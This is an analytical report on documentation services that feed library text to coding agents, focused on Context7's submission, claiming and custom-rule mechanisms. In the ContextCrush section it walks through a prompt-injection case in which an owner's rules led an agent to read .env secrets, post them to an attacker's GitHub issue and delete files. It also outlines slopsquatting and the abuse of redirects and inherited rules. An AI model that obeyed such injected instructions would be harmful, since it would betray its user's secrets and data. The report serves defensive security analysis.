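# Library documentation services for coding agents and the risk of poisoned documentation

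## Why coding agents fetch library documentation, and how it reaches them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and writing files, running commands and calling tools. Nearly all software depends on libraries, which are packages of code that other people publish and keep revising. A program uses a library through its application programming interface (API), which consists of the names of the library's functions, the arguments they take and the values they return. Library authors describe the API in documentation, which they used to write only for human programmers. Documentation services now store or fetch this documentation and return passages of it to coding agents on request.

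Some of these services accept text from anyone, and the agents that read it can often change files and run programs on the user's machine. Whoever writes the documentation can therefore influence what happens on that machine. Documentation is poisoned when someone has written or altered it to make an agent act against its user's interests.

### Libraries change after training ends

A language model that doesn't look up a library's documentation relies on its training data, which developers freeze well before the model is released. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, the summary of a talk by an engineer on Google's Gemini software, puts this gap at six to twelve months. The data become more outdated after release, but the model keeps writing calls that were current when the data were frozen. Where the data contain nothing relevant, it may write a call that never existed.

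Version 16 of Next.js, a framework for building websites, introduced the functions `connection()` and `forbidden()` and the caching directive `'use cache'`. None of these appeared in the training data of the models that were current when Vercel, the company behind Next.js, ran its tests. Without documentation, agents write incorrect code for these features or fall back on older patterns, according to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. Conversely, a project may stay on an old version of Next.js while the model writes calls that exist only in a newer one. An agent therefore needs documentation for the version the project has installed, which is not always the latest.

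### Whether documentation improves the code

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, ran a controlled test of this. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and chose eleven models whose training data ended before then. For each change, they asked every model to write a short program using the new interface. In one condition the prompt contained only a brief description of the change, and in the other it also contained the full API documentation. A judge model then decided whether each program contained any attempt to adopt the change, and the researchers ran the programs that did against the exact library version.

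With only the brief note, 74.64% of the programs adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 92.87% adopted it, and 66.36% of those ran. The share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran therefore rose from about 32% to about 62%.

That is a large gain, but much of the code was still broken. The models had the most trouble with changes to existing functions, probably because the old and new usage look so alike. On these changes, CodeLlama-13B's share of runnable code fell from 41.90% to 14.29% when it had the full documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their drafts against the documentation raised the share of runnable code by a further 11% in relative terms. The models are old and mostly small, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. Every condition also included some description of the change, so the test measures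 what full documentation adds to a short note, not what it adds to no description at all.

Vendors have tested newer models and reported larger effects, but with weaker study designs. Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave Google's Gemini models 117 programming prompts with and without a "skill", a small package of instructions that an agent can load (*Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*). The skill described Google's current software development kits (SDKs, the libraries through which programs use Gemini) and pointed to the live documentation, which the model could download. Google reports that the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's pass rate from 28.2% to 96.6%. But a response failed only if it used one of Google's old SDKs, so a program that didn't work could still pass.

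Vercel's test targeted the new Next.js features. Agents passed 53% of the tasks with no documentation. Making a documentation skill available didn't change the rate, because in 56% of cases the agent never loaded it. Explicitly telling agents to use the skill raised the rate to 79%, and putting an index of documentation files in a project file that the agent sees at every turn raised it to 100%. Vercel's reported pass rates would all fit a suite of only 19 tasks, where each task would be worth about five percentage points, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact figures.

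How much documentation helps also depends on what else the agent can read. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions of a repository's own code gave no benefit once the agent could open the source. That experiment did not cover documentation for outside libraries, but an agent can often open the source of an installed library too, and the gains above may not fully carry over when it can. The case for supplying documentation is strongest when the interface is new or obscure. For less common libraries, Chen (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, found that retrieved documentation improved results by 83% to 220%, and that example code contributed more than descriptive text or parameter lists.

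Ashik and colleagues, Google and Vercel all used documentation from the libraries' own publishers, so their results support giving an agent accurate text but are not evidence that any documentation service's text is accurate.

### From a tool call to a command

A model's context is the text it takes as input when it produces its next output, including the user's request, the files it has opened, and the results of earlier commands. The model relies on the program that runs it, called the host, to fetch anything else. It outputs a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the host carries out the call and adds the result to the context.

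Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common interface between agents and outside services. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a shared protocol reduces the number of integrations needed to connect M models to N tools from M × N to M + N. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, found MCP support in eight of them, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

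A documentation lookup usually follows the steps below. The general sequence is based on how *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes the protocol, and the tool names come from Context7, a documentation service from Upstash.

1. The host connects to the MCP server and copies the names and descriptions of its tools into the model's context.
2. The user asks for code that involves some library, and the model outputs a tool call with the library's name (`resolve-library-id`). The service returns matching entries, an entry being one library's record with its text and settings.
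3. The model picks an entry and makes a second call with the entry's identifier and a question (`query-docs`).
4. The service selects snippets, short passages or code examples cut from the documentation, and returns them. The host adds them to the context.
5. With that text in front of it, the model writes code, edits files or runs a command, for instance one that installs a package.

Coding agents can fetch documentation without being asked by the user. Awesome Copilot's *Context7*, a ready-made instruction file for coding agents, directs the agent to look up documentation on its own whenever a task depends on an outside library, and to do so before writing code. The file also advises treating the text as "helpful but not infallible". In a sample of 557 real coding sessions, *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents initiated 70.2% of their documentation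 consultations themselves, while only 7.5% followed a failure. But API references made up only 1.3% of the documentation interactions in those sessions. Agents did far more of their reading in instruction files and their own working notes, so a poisoned reference page would have had few chances to affect the typical session in that sample.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell description from command

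Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system but writes something the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

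The SQL in the title is a language for querying databases. Attackers have long entered SQL commands into web forms, and programmers can prevent these attacks by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one sequence of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Developers can mark tool output as data and train models to give it less authority than the user's words, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) shows that models misjudge which role a piece of text belongs to, and that attacks succeed more often when they do. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

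Documentation is a harder case than the CV because a CV shouldn't contain instructions, while honest documentation is full of them. It tells readers to install a package, set an option or run a command before the first build, and the user wants the agent to do these things. A filter that removed every instruction would remove much of what makes the documentation useful, and a poisoned instruction can look exactly like the legitimate ones around it.

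An attacker can also do harm without including an instruction. A model can treat a false code example purely as information and still cause harm by copying it into the user's program. Chen found that examples help models more than prose does, so examples may also be the most useful part of a page to poison.

### Read-only tools and the agent's permissions

A documentation tool only returns text, so its developer can truthfully attach MCP's read-only label, which indicates that a tool does not modify its environment. Such labels are hints, and client programs must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even when the label is accurate, connecting the tool can still be harmful.

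The label describes only the tool, which does nothing dangerous itself. The danger comes from the agent, which has permission to edit files, run commands and reach the network. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a component with many privileges that uses them on behalf of someone who has few. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says the potential damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. An agent that can run any command under the user's account could read the user's keys and delete the user's work, while one that can only propose edits could at worst propose a bad edit.

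MCP's specification requires the user's consent before an agent invokes a tool. But when users approve a documentation lookup, they approve only the query, and the danger comes from what the agent does with the documentation it gets back.

### Invented package names

Programmers install libraries from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Models sometimes produce an install command for a package that does not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes the nonexistent packages it recommends, and publishes malicious packages under those names. When a programmer later runs an install command from the model that contains one of those names, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine.

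Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Of 2,282 invented names, someone had registered only 25 within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it leaves out agents that can look things up, which may invent names much less often.

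An invented package name can spread much further through written instructions than through a single conversation. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes `react-codeshift`, a name that blends those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name entered a public collection of model-written skills in October 2025, and people copied the files without checking them. By the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, 237 repositories contained instructions for agents to run it. After the usual first-day burst of downloads from automated scanners, the empty package was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts cannot prove it.

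Official documentation can contain the same fault. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes how the manual for MikroORM, a database library, included an instruction to run a package that nobody had registered.

Good documentation protects against invented names because the agent can copy the right one. But an attacker who can edit the documentation can publish a package and write its name into the installation instructions, without waiting for a model to invent a name.

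### Three arrangements for supplying the text

It therefore matters who can write what the agent reads. Context7 accepts submitted repositories, websites and other files. Context Hub accepts changes from outside contributors after a review. Some publishers serve only their own documentation. Google does this through its MCP server for the Gemini API, presented in *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills* (Nguyen, 2026), and Next.js ships its documentation inside the package that programmers install.

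| Arrangement | Who can supply text | What stands between the writer and the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open submission | Anyone | The service's own ranking and screening | Context7 |
| Reviewed contributions | Outside contributors | A reviewer who accepts or rejects each change | Context Hub |
| Publisher-only | The library's publisher | The publisher's control over its site or package | Gemini API Docs MCP; Next.js |

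Reading documentation inside the package adds no new party to trust, because a project that uses Next.js, for example, already runs its publisher's code. But publisher-only sources leave many small libraries uncovered, because each publisher has to provide its own source and many have nobody with the time. An open service can cover those libraries without waiting for their authors, but only by taking text from other people.

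## Context7: who can add, claim and edit a library's documentation

Context7 belongs to Upstash, a company that sells hosted databases. By mid-2026 it held entries for more than 110,000 libraries, according to Gules in *How Redis Search Powers Millions of Searches in Context7*. Upstash wrote little of this documentation. Its public README, *Context7 Platform*, describes the entries as community contributions and does not guarantee that they are accurate, complete or secure. Upstash has published the code of the MCP server but not the code that parses repositories and crawls websites, so outsiders depend on the company's documentation and blog to learn how text gets into an entry. Upstash revised that documentation several times during 2026, and some of the revisions changed who can add, claim or edit entries.

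### Adding a library

Anyone can add a public library, whether or not they own it. According to Context7's guide to adding libraries, as of 24 November 2026, a submitter pastes a repository's address into a web form, and Context7 reads the files and creates the entry. The form has no other fields. Someone who wants to limit which folders Context7 reads must add a configuration file named `context7.json` to the repository, which requires write access or a maintainer's approval.

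A submitter therefore can't alter the text of someone else's repository, but can create a repository, fill it with their own text and submit it.

The service also accepts websites, OpenAPI specifications (machine-readable descriptions of web interfaces) and llms.txt files (plain-text guides that a site publishes for language models). According to Context7's API guide, an entry's identifier records its source. For example, `/vercel/next.js` is the repository `next.js` in Vercel's GitHub account, while `/websites/uploadcare` is a website. One library can have many entries. According to Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), a search for Next.js turns up dozens of related repositories and sites, some of which may be copies made by other people.

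Context7 reads documentation files from a repository in formats such as Markdown, reStructuredText, AsciiDoc, HTML, plain text and Jupyter notebooks. It also reads PDF and Word files, which it converts to text. It skips pages written mainly in a language other than English. According to the July 2026 copy of Context7's *Library Owners*, it also skips changelogs, licences and folders whose names suggest old material, such as `archive` or `deprecated`, unless the configuration file sets other exclusions.

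Context7 normally ignores source code, but if a repository has little or no documentation, it generates examples from the code. This happens automatically for public repositories, and nobody can switch it off. The owner of a private repository has to request it.

Context7 processes documentation files before agents receive them. Akar's *Introducing Context7* lists five stages: Context7 extracts code examples, has language models add short explanations, converts the results into numerical vectors to allow search by meaning, ranks them for relevance, and caches them for fast delivery. The sentence that introduces a code example may therefore come from a model rather than the library's authors. Upstash uses several models to write these explanations. Stronger models, including Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, periodically score the explanations, and Upstash gives less work to the models that score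 badly. The scores measure a model's overall performance, so a model with a good average could still misdescribe an individual example.

### How changes reach an existing entry

When an agent requests a library's documentation, Context7 checks the age of its copy and reads the source again if the copy is over a set age limit. It doesn't watch every repository for changes. As of 23 November 2026, Context7's refresh rules set the limit at one day for the 100 most popular libraries, 15 days for the rest of the top 1,000, 30 days for the rest of the top 5,000 and 45 days for all others. The limit is ten days longer for websites and llms.txt files.

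The refresh runs in the background, so the agent whose request triggered it still receives the old text. For an unpopular library, that text could be many months old, because Context7 does not refresh an entry that nobody requests. If maintainers delete a false instruction from a small library's documentation, agents may keep receiving it for more than six weeks.

Any logged-in user can also start a refresh for most public libraries, and maintainers can install a GitHub Action that starts one whenever they make changes to the default branch. This makes corrections faster, but it could also help an attacker. Someone who got false text into a repository could trigger a refresh and then remove the text. If Upstash's screening missed it, the copy in Context7 would remain until the next refresh.

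If the repository disappears, Context7 keeps serving the last version it read. After confirming the loss at least a day later, it puts a notice on the library's web page and on the owner's administration page. An agent using the MCP tools does not open those pages, so it would not see the notice.

If a website's start page has moved to a new host, the crawler follows it there, unless Context7 doesn't crawl that host. Whoever controls the old address can therefore influence where the next version of the text comes from. To guard against accidental loss, Context7 keeps the previous version if a crawl finds fewer than 10% of that version's pages.

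### One Next.js question, from search to snippet

Suppose a user asks an agent to restrict part of a Next.js site to logged-in visitors. The model's `resolve-library-id` call includes the library's name and a query describing what the model needs. Josh and Akar point out in *Context7 Without Context Bloat* that the model writes this query itself, so Upstash receives the model's wording and not the user's prompt.

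Context7 returns a list of matching entries. Upstash's example from December 2025 has two, both titled "Next.js". One is Vercel's repository, and the other is a copy at `/enesakar/next.js` whose description calls it "the most comprehensive and trustable Next.js documentation". Each result gives the entry's identifier, description, number of snippets, benchmark score and source reputation. Both entries have a benchmark score of 82.2, and the copy has one more snippet than the original. Apart from the account name in the identifier, the clearest warning is the reputation rating, which is high for Vercel's entry and low for the copy.

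In an example from Context7's search documentation, evidently for Next.js, the underlying record also gives the branch, the date of the last update, the number of GitHub stars and the available versions. The model has to choose an entry using such details before seeing any of the documentation.

The `query-docs` call that follows can also specify a preferred programming language. Context7 searches the entry's snippets by meaning and uses another model to rank them by relevance. Upstash moved this ranking to its own servers in early 2026. In its internal benchmark of more than 80 coding questions, the change cut the average documentation an agent received from about 9,700 tokens to 3,300. The shorter reply costs less, but it may also leave the agent with fewer correct passages that could contradict a false one.

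The sample reply in Context7's *Get documentation context*, as of 26 November 2026, happens to cover this task. It contains one code snippet and one passage of prose, with these main fields:

| Field | Contents in the Next.js example |
|---|---|
| `libraryId` | `/vercel/next.js`, the entry that supplied the text |
| `codeTitle` and `codeDescription` | "Middleware Authentication Example" and a sentence about what it shows |
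| `codeId` | The location of the source file in Vercel's repository |
| `codeList` | The TypeScript code itself |
| `breadcrumb` and `content` | "Routing > Middleware" and the start of a prose explanation |
| `rank` | The order of relevance: 1 for the prose, 2 for the code |

The code looks for a cookie named `token` and sends visitors without one to the login page, but it doesn't check whether the token is valid. The sample is only an illustration of the format, but if an agent copied it and added no check elsewhere, the app would let in anyone who set a cookie with that name.

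A reply can also contain a `rules` object. According to the June 2026 copy of Context7's reference, this object separates rules from the library's owner, rules the user's team has set for that library, and rules the team has set for all libraries. These distinctions appear in the JSON format, but Context7 returns plain text by default, with each code example under its title along with its source and description.

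The model can specify a library version in either the identifier or the question. If the version is in the identifier and Context7 has not indexed it, the service returns the closest documentation it has, with a note at the top if that documentation is for a different release. If the version is only in the question and Context7 has no matching release, it returns the current documentation without a note. An agent working on a project that uses an old version of Next.js can therefore receive documentation for another version, sometimes without warning.

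Context7 also offers a single-request search, in which the service selects up to four libraries, searches them together and returns a combined answer. This saves a call, but the agent no longer inspects the list of entries or chooses among them.

### Claiming an entry

An entry needs no owner, and Context7 can serve it indefinitely without one. A library's maintainers can claim it if they want to manage its settings through Context7's website. By late November 2026 they could do this for Git repositories, websites, llms.txt files and OpenAPI specifications that someone had added by address. Context7's claiming guide sets out the procedure:

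1. The claimant opens the entry's administration page and chooses to claim it.
2. Context7 generates a short text with two fields. `url` contains the address of the entry on Context7, and `public_key` contains a string that identifies the claimant's teamspace, which is a group account.
3. For a repository, the claimant saves the text as `context7.json` in the root folder of the default branch. For a website, the claimant can publish the file anywhere under the address where Context7's crawl begins, and then gives Context7 the file's location.
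4. Context7 fetches the file and compares both fields with the values it expects. If they match, the teamspace becomes the owner.

This procedure proves only that someone could publish a particular file in the right place, not that the claimant wrote the library or that the repository is the official one. A person who copies Next.js into their own account and submits the copy can claim that entry, just as Vercel can claim the original.

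The claimant may not need write access. Outsiders can propose changes to an open-source project through pull requests, which maintainers accept or reject. A pull request that adds `context7.json` can look like routine configuration, and Upstash encourages contributors to propose such files. If the maintainers accept a file that contains an outsider's key, the outsider could pass the check. Similarly, if a website lets users upload files under the documentation's address, a user might be able to publish a valid file. Both risks follow from the documented procedure, not from reports of actual attacks. Maintainers can guard against the first by checking whose key a proposed file contains.

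Private repositories work differently. The teamspace that adds one becomes its owner automatically.

### What an owner can change

Claiming a library lets its owner control which parts of the repository or website Context7 reads, as well as text and settings that exist only on Context7. The owner cannot edit individual snippets on Context7. The documentation still comes from the repository or website, which the owner can usually edit anyway.

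The owner of a repository chooses the branch, which folders to include, and which folders and files to leave out. These settings have ordinary uses, such as excluding internal notes. But an owner could also select a branch that few people visit, so that agents read different text from what people see on the repository's front page. A careful reader could discover this from the source location attached to each snippet. For a website, the owner sets the address where the crawl begins and can display a different address to users.

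The owner also sets the entry's name (up to 100 characters) and description (up to 500), which agents see while choosing an entry. In June 2026, according to Context7's *Claim Your Library*, the service used an owner's name only when its language model could not generate one with high confidence. By November the owner's name and description replaced the generated ones. Context7 now checks both and rejects instructions to agents, slogans and promotional offers. The self-praising description in Upstash's Next.js example would probably fail that check.

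#### Custom rules

Custom rules are short guidelines for coding agents that the owner attaches to the entry. According to both the June and the November 2026 documentation, an owner can add up to 50 rules of up to 255 characters each. The total of 12,750 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, is enough for a detailed set of instructions. Upstash's examples are harmless. One tells agents to import components from the main package, and another tells them never to write API keys into the code.

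Context7 returns the rules with the documentation, as recommendations the agent should follow. Unlike the snippets, the rules need not appear in the library's documentation. An owner can type them into the administration page, where someone reading the repository will not see them. The ContextCrush disclosure concerned owners' ability to send rules to agents this way.

Owners can also put rules in the repository's `context7.json` without claiming the library. A submitter who controls a repository can therefore attach rules to its entry from the start, and a contributor can propose rules for someone else's project in a pull request.

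As of 9 November 2026, Context7's guide for library owners described a check on each new set of rules in that file. The check rejects rules that would make an agent act against its user, for instance by reading passwords, sending data elsewhere or running downloaded scripts. If any rule is rejected, Context7 discards the whole set and removes the earlier rules too. The July copy of the guide did not mention this check, but the check may have existed before the guide described it.

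#### Benchmark questions and usage data

Context7 rates each entry by having language models score the answers it gives to common questions. Upstash wrote in December 2025 that owners could customize those questions, which would give them some influence over their entry's rating. By 24 November 2026, Context7's documentation index described the questions as ones people had actually asked about the library. That change would reduce owners' influence, but the index doesn't indicate whether they can still add their own questions.

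Owners can also see how often agents request the documentation and which topics developers ask about. This helps maintainers find gaps, but it would also show a malicious owner which topics are most worth targeting.

#### Redirects, transfers and removal

An owner can redirect requests for one entry to another, which is useful when a project moves to a new repository. In June 2026, a program that requested a redirected entry received an error with the new identifier and had to make another request. By late November, Context7 followed up to three redirects itself and returned the final entry's documentation. The returned text starts with a one-line note naming the old and new identifiers.

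Through a redirect, an agent that chose a reputable entry can receive text from an entry it never assessed. Context7 refuses a redirect that points to itself, creates a loop or makes a chain longer than three. The documented restrictions do not require an entry's owner to control the destination. For a user who wants text from a particular publisher, the note at the top is the main sign that the source has changed.

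An owner can transfer the claim to another teamspace. The documentation index does not mention the recipient having to provide new proof. The owner can also block the library, which deletes its documentation from Context7 and cannot be undone.

In June, only a teamspace's owners and administrators could edit these settings, while ordinary members could view them. According to the newest copy of Context7's claiming guide, from 26 November 2026, every member can now edit them, but only owners and administrators can transfer or remove ownership.

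### Settings that outlast their owner

When a teamspace gives up its claim to a library, the settings stay in place, and another user can then claim the library and will inherit them. Upstash warns about this in both the June and the November copies of the claiming guide.

The next claimant still has to publish a key in the repository or on the website, so the warning doesn't mean that any stranger can take over an abandoned entry. The greater concern is the configuration that the previous owner leaves in place. Suppose a maintainer adds a custom rule recommending a certain package, then leaves the project and gives up the claim. Agents presumably keep receiving the rule. If someone later takes over the package, the rule will direct agents to whatever the new publisher puts there.

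The remaining maintainers might never learn of the rule, because it doesn't have to appear in the repository. They would find it if they claimed the entry themselves and checked the administration page. The November guide describes a safety check for new sets of rules, but doesn't state that Context7 rechecks old ones when an entry changes owners. New owners therefore have good reason to review every inherited setting before relying on the entry.

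### Answers that Context7 researches for itself

When a library's documentation has no good answer to a question, Context7 now has an agent look for one in the source code, and it serves the result to later users. Upstash explains the feature in a June 2026 blog post, *How Context7 Researches Its Own Weak Spots*.

The company first ran the agent while the user waited. On a set of hard questions, this raised Upstash's quality score from 4 to 6.5 out of 10. But each query cost about 30 times as much as an ordinary search, and some took three or four minutes. Upstash withdrew that version after a couple of days.

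The later version researches questions after Context7 has responded to them. Upstash's benchmark scores Context7's responses, and a low score starts an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agent clones the library's repository and answers the question from what it finds there. Upstash stores the answer in a separate search index called `dynamic-context`, and Context7 uses the answer when someone asks a similar question. When an answer expires, an agent researches the question again. The score on the hard questions rose from 4.0 to 6.4 with this version, though Upstash acknowledges that it uses its own benchmark both to measure the score and to choose what to research.

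The feature adds model-written answers and code snippets. It does not change the repository or the main documentation index, but agents receive text from both indexes in the same reply. In June 2026, about 17% of the code snippets that Context7 served came from `dynamic-context`. The library's authors did not write those snippets as documentation, and Upstash's post describes no step in which they approve them. Owners do receive suggestions for improving their documentation, based on the questions it answered badly.

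In JSON replies, the `isDynamic` field marks a researched snippet and `sourceFile` names its source file. The June reference defines no equivalent fields for the default plain-text format, so an agent may be unable to tell a researched answer from an excerpt of the official documentation.

The research agent is also open to influence in ways that ordinary indexing is not. It reads source code, so a misleading comment in a program file might affect an answer even if the documentation is sound. It also takes its question from an outside user's agent, and someone could try to hide an instruction in that question. Upstash does not discuss either possibility in its post, but it says it has not let the research agent search the web because it was concerned about outdated and malicious content.

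### Who can change what

The user's own team can also add text. On a paid plan, a teamspace can have rules for one library or for all of them, and Context7 places these before the documentation it returns. Only the teamspace's owners and administrators can edit the rules, according to Context7's June 2026 guide to team rules. The rules affect only that team's requests.

In November 2026, these parties could change a public entry or what an agent received from it:

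| Party | What it can change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Which repository, website or file becomes an entry | The address of a public source |
| Claimed owner | The entry's name, description, branch, folders, versions and custom rules; redirects, transfers and removal from the service | A file with the matching key in the repository or on the website |
| Upstream contributor | The documentation and code that Context7 reads; the settings in `context7.json`, including custom rules | Write access, or a maintainer who accepts the change |
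| Upstash | Snippet descriptions, generated examples and researched answers; ranking and screening; whether an entry stays available | Control of the service |
| User's own team | Rules that precede the documentation; which libraries the team's agents can search | An owner or administrator role in the team's account, plus a paid plan to add rules |

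## ContextCrush: library owners' rules delivered as instructions

On 5 March 2026, Noma Security, which sells security products for AI systems, disclosed a flaw in Context7 that it named ContextCrush. Context7 lets a library's owner attach custom rules, which are guidelines for coding agents, to the library's entry. An owner could write a harmful rule, and Context7 would deliver it to any agent that requested the library's documentation.

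Most public information about the flaw comes from Noma, which had a commercial interest in making it look serious. The basic finding is still credible because Upstash's later guide for library owners describes a check that rejects this kind of rule.

### How a rule reached the agent

When an agent requested documentation, Context7 returned the library owner's rules with the relevant snippets. Noma found that Context7 passed on the rules word for word, without filtering them or marking them as another party's text. The agent received both in a single reply, with nothing separating the rules from the documentation, from a server its user had chosen to connect.

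A filter could have stopped an openly malicious rule before any agent saw it. A label would have been weaker protection, because models often misjudge how much authority text has. But it would have given the model a reason to treat the rule as an outside suggestion, and helped a user reading the agent's log later see where the instruction came from.

The rules field was also easier to use for an attack than the documentation itself. An attacker who poisons the documentation has to guess what users will ask, because Context7 returns only the passages that match the question. They also have to make the harmful step look like part of the setup. Context7 sends custom rules with the documentation whatever the question is, and those rules normally contain instructions for the agent.

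Upstash was already screening submitted documentation and skills for prompt injection, according to Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7*, a company blog post from February 2026. The post doesn't mention custom rules. If Noma's account is right, an instruction that Upstash would have blocked in a repository's documentation could still have reached agents through the rules field.

### The demonstration

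Noma demonstrated the attack with a poisoned library entry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the attacker registers a new library on Context7 using a GitHub account and puts malicious instructions in its custom rules. The attacker then waits for a developer's coding agent to look up the library, and never contacts the developer's machine.

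In the demonstration, the agent then looked for `.env` files, which programmers commonly use to keep passwords and API keys out of their code. It sent the contents to a repository the attacker controlled, using a GitHub issue, which is normally a bug report or a request. Finally, it deleted local files because the rule described this as cleanup.

| Stage | What happened | What it required |
|---|---|---|
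| Delivery | Context7 returned the malicious rule with the documentation | A routine request for the attacker's library |
| Reading secrets | The agent found and read `.env` files | Permission to read those files |
| Sending them out | The agent put the contents in a GitHub issue | Network access and a GitHub login |
| Deletion | The agent deleted files on the machine | Permission to delete files or run commands |

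Context7 only delivered the instructions, and the agent carried them out with permissions it already had. The result would therefore have depended heavily on the agent's settings. Anthropic, for example, stated in its 2025 documentation for Claude Code that sensitive operations need the user's explicit approval. With such a setting, the developer could have refused the deletion, though someone who approves dozens of commands a day might well have approved a cleanup task too.

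Noma showed that the attack could work from start to finish, but did not report which models it tested, how often the attack succeeded or what approval settings the agent had. The demonstration therefore cannot be used to estimate how many agents would have obeyed the rule. A model that recognised the request as suspicious could have ignored it.

### Who could have used the flaw, and against whom

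Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Context7 MCP server had around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads. These figures overstate how many people any one malicious rule could have reached, because only agents that selected the attacker's entry would have received the rule. An attacker with a newly registered library would have needed developers to ask for it by name, or agents to choose it over a better-known entry. Noma argued that attackers could make this more likely by manipulating Context7's popularity badges.

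The owner of a popular library would already have had many users to target, but such an owner can usually attack them anyway by putting malicious code in the library itself. The rules field added a less noticeable method that also worked on developers who looked up the documentation without installing the library.

The flaw gave more new power to people who didn't control any code the victim would run than to people who did. People without that control could attach rules to their own copy of a well-known project. The copied documentation could be accurate throughout, so a developer who checked the agent's code against the official manual would find no discrepancy.

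### From the report to the fix

According to its timeline, Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026, Upstash accepted the report on 19 February, and a fix was in production on 23 February. Noma also describes a fix within two days. This fits the timeline if Noma counted working days from the acceptance, since 19 February was a Thursday and 23 February was the following Monday, or if Upstash wrote the fix within two days and deployed it later.

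Upstash responded quickly on either reading. Upstash's *Security Policy* sets targets of 48 hours to acknowledge a report and 30 days to resolve a critical vulnerability. Noma published its findings ten days after the fix, so attackers who learned of the flaw from the disclosure could not use it in its original form.

Noma saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in the wild. HOL, a company that tracks vulnerabilities in AI tools and sells software to guard against them, had not marked it as exploited when it last checked the public record on 17 November 2026. These findings are only partly reassuring, because an outside researcher can't see which rules Context7 had stored or which agents had received them, and a developer whose agent deleted files might have blamed the agent. Upstash could have searched the stored rules for suspicious instructions, but neither Noma's timeline nor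 the magazine's report mentions such a search.

### What the fix changed

Infosecurity Magazine describes the fix as "rule sanitisation and additional safeguards". Sanitising text generally means removing or neutralising its dangerous parts, but the magazine doesn't explain what Context7 removes or what the additional safeguards are.

Upstash's own safety pages don't discuss library owners' custom rules. Context7's *Security*, last updated in March 2026, covers data handling, access control and the detection of malicious content, but doesn't mention ContextCrush. In May, *Prompt Injection Detection* described screening of documentation and skills files. The November copy of its successor, *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection*, explains how the service checks public documentation before indexing it.

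Context7 kept owners' rules after the fix. In June 2026, more than three months later, its API reference still listed a field for them, `libraryOwn`. A program that requests JSON could use this field to discard the rules. The reference's only example of the default plain-text format contains a code snippet and no rules, so it doesn't show whether the fix resolved half of Noma's complaint, that an agent couldn't tell that an owner wrote the rules.

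The best public evidence of filtering comes from Upstash's guide for library owners, which in November 2026 described a check on rules in `context7.json` files. The stated grounds for rejection cover reading secrets and sending them out, two of the three effects in Noma's demonstration. The check may be the February fix or a later addition, and it isn't clear from the guide whether the check also covers rules an owner types into the administration page.

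Custom rules are hard to filter. When Upstash screens documentation, an instruction addressed to an AI agent is a warning sign, because most manuals don't contain one. But every custom rule is an instruction to an agent, so a filter has to judge what the rule would make the agent do. A legitimate rule might tell agents to load the database password from the `.env` file and never write it into the code. A malicious rule could mention the same file and password. Blocking certain words would reject the legitimate rule too, while a language model that judges the rule's purpose could make mistakes or be misled by careful wording.

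A filter aimed at theft and deletion can also miss subtler attacks, such as a rule recommending a package that the attacker controls. The fix probably made the attack Noma demonstrated much harder, but a library's owner can still send instructions to other people's agents, which is what made the attack possible.

### CVE-2026-75130 and the version number

The flaw entered the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of security vulnerabilities, nearly six months after the fix. VulnCheck, a threat-intelligence company authorised to add entries, published CVE-2026-75130 on 18 August 2026. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits Eli Ainhorn, a researcher at Noma, with the discovery. It classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise input that goes into a language model's prompt.

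The entry describes the flaw as present in Context7 "through 2.1.2". Version numbers make sense for software that people install, where the flaw stays on each machine until its owner installs a corrected version. Only one of Context7's two parts, the MCP server, works this way. Developers can install it, and its package, `@upstash/context7-mcp`, has version numbers of this form. The other part, the backend, supplies the documentation and the rules. It runs on Upstash's computers, so Upstash can change it for everyone at once.

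Noma describes a fix "in production", which suggests that Upstash changed the backend. If so, every user got the fix on 23 February, including those still running version 2.1.2. Before then, installing a different version would not have stopped the backend from sending a malicious rule. Some developers connect to an MCP server that Upstash hosts, so they have no installed version to update.

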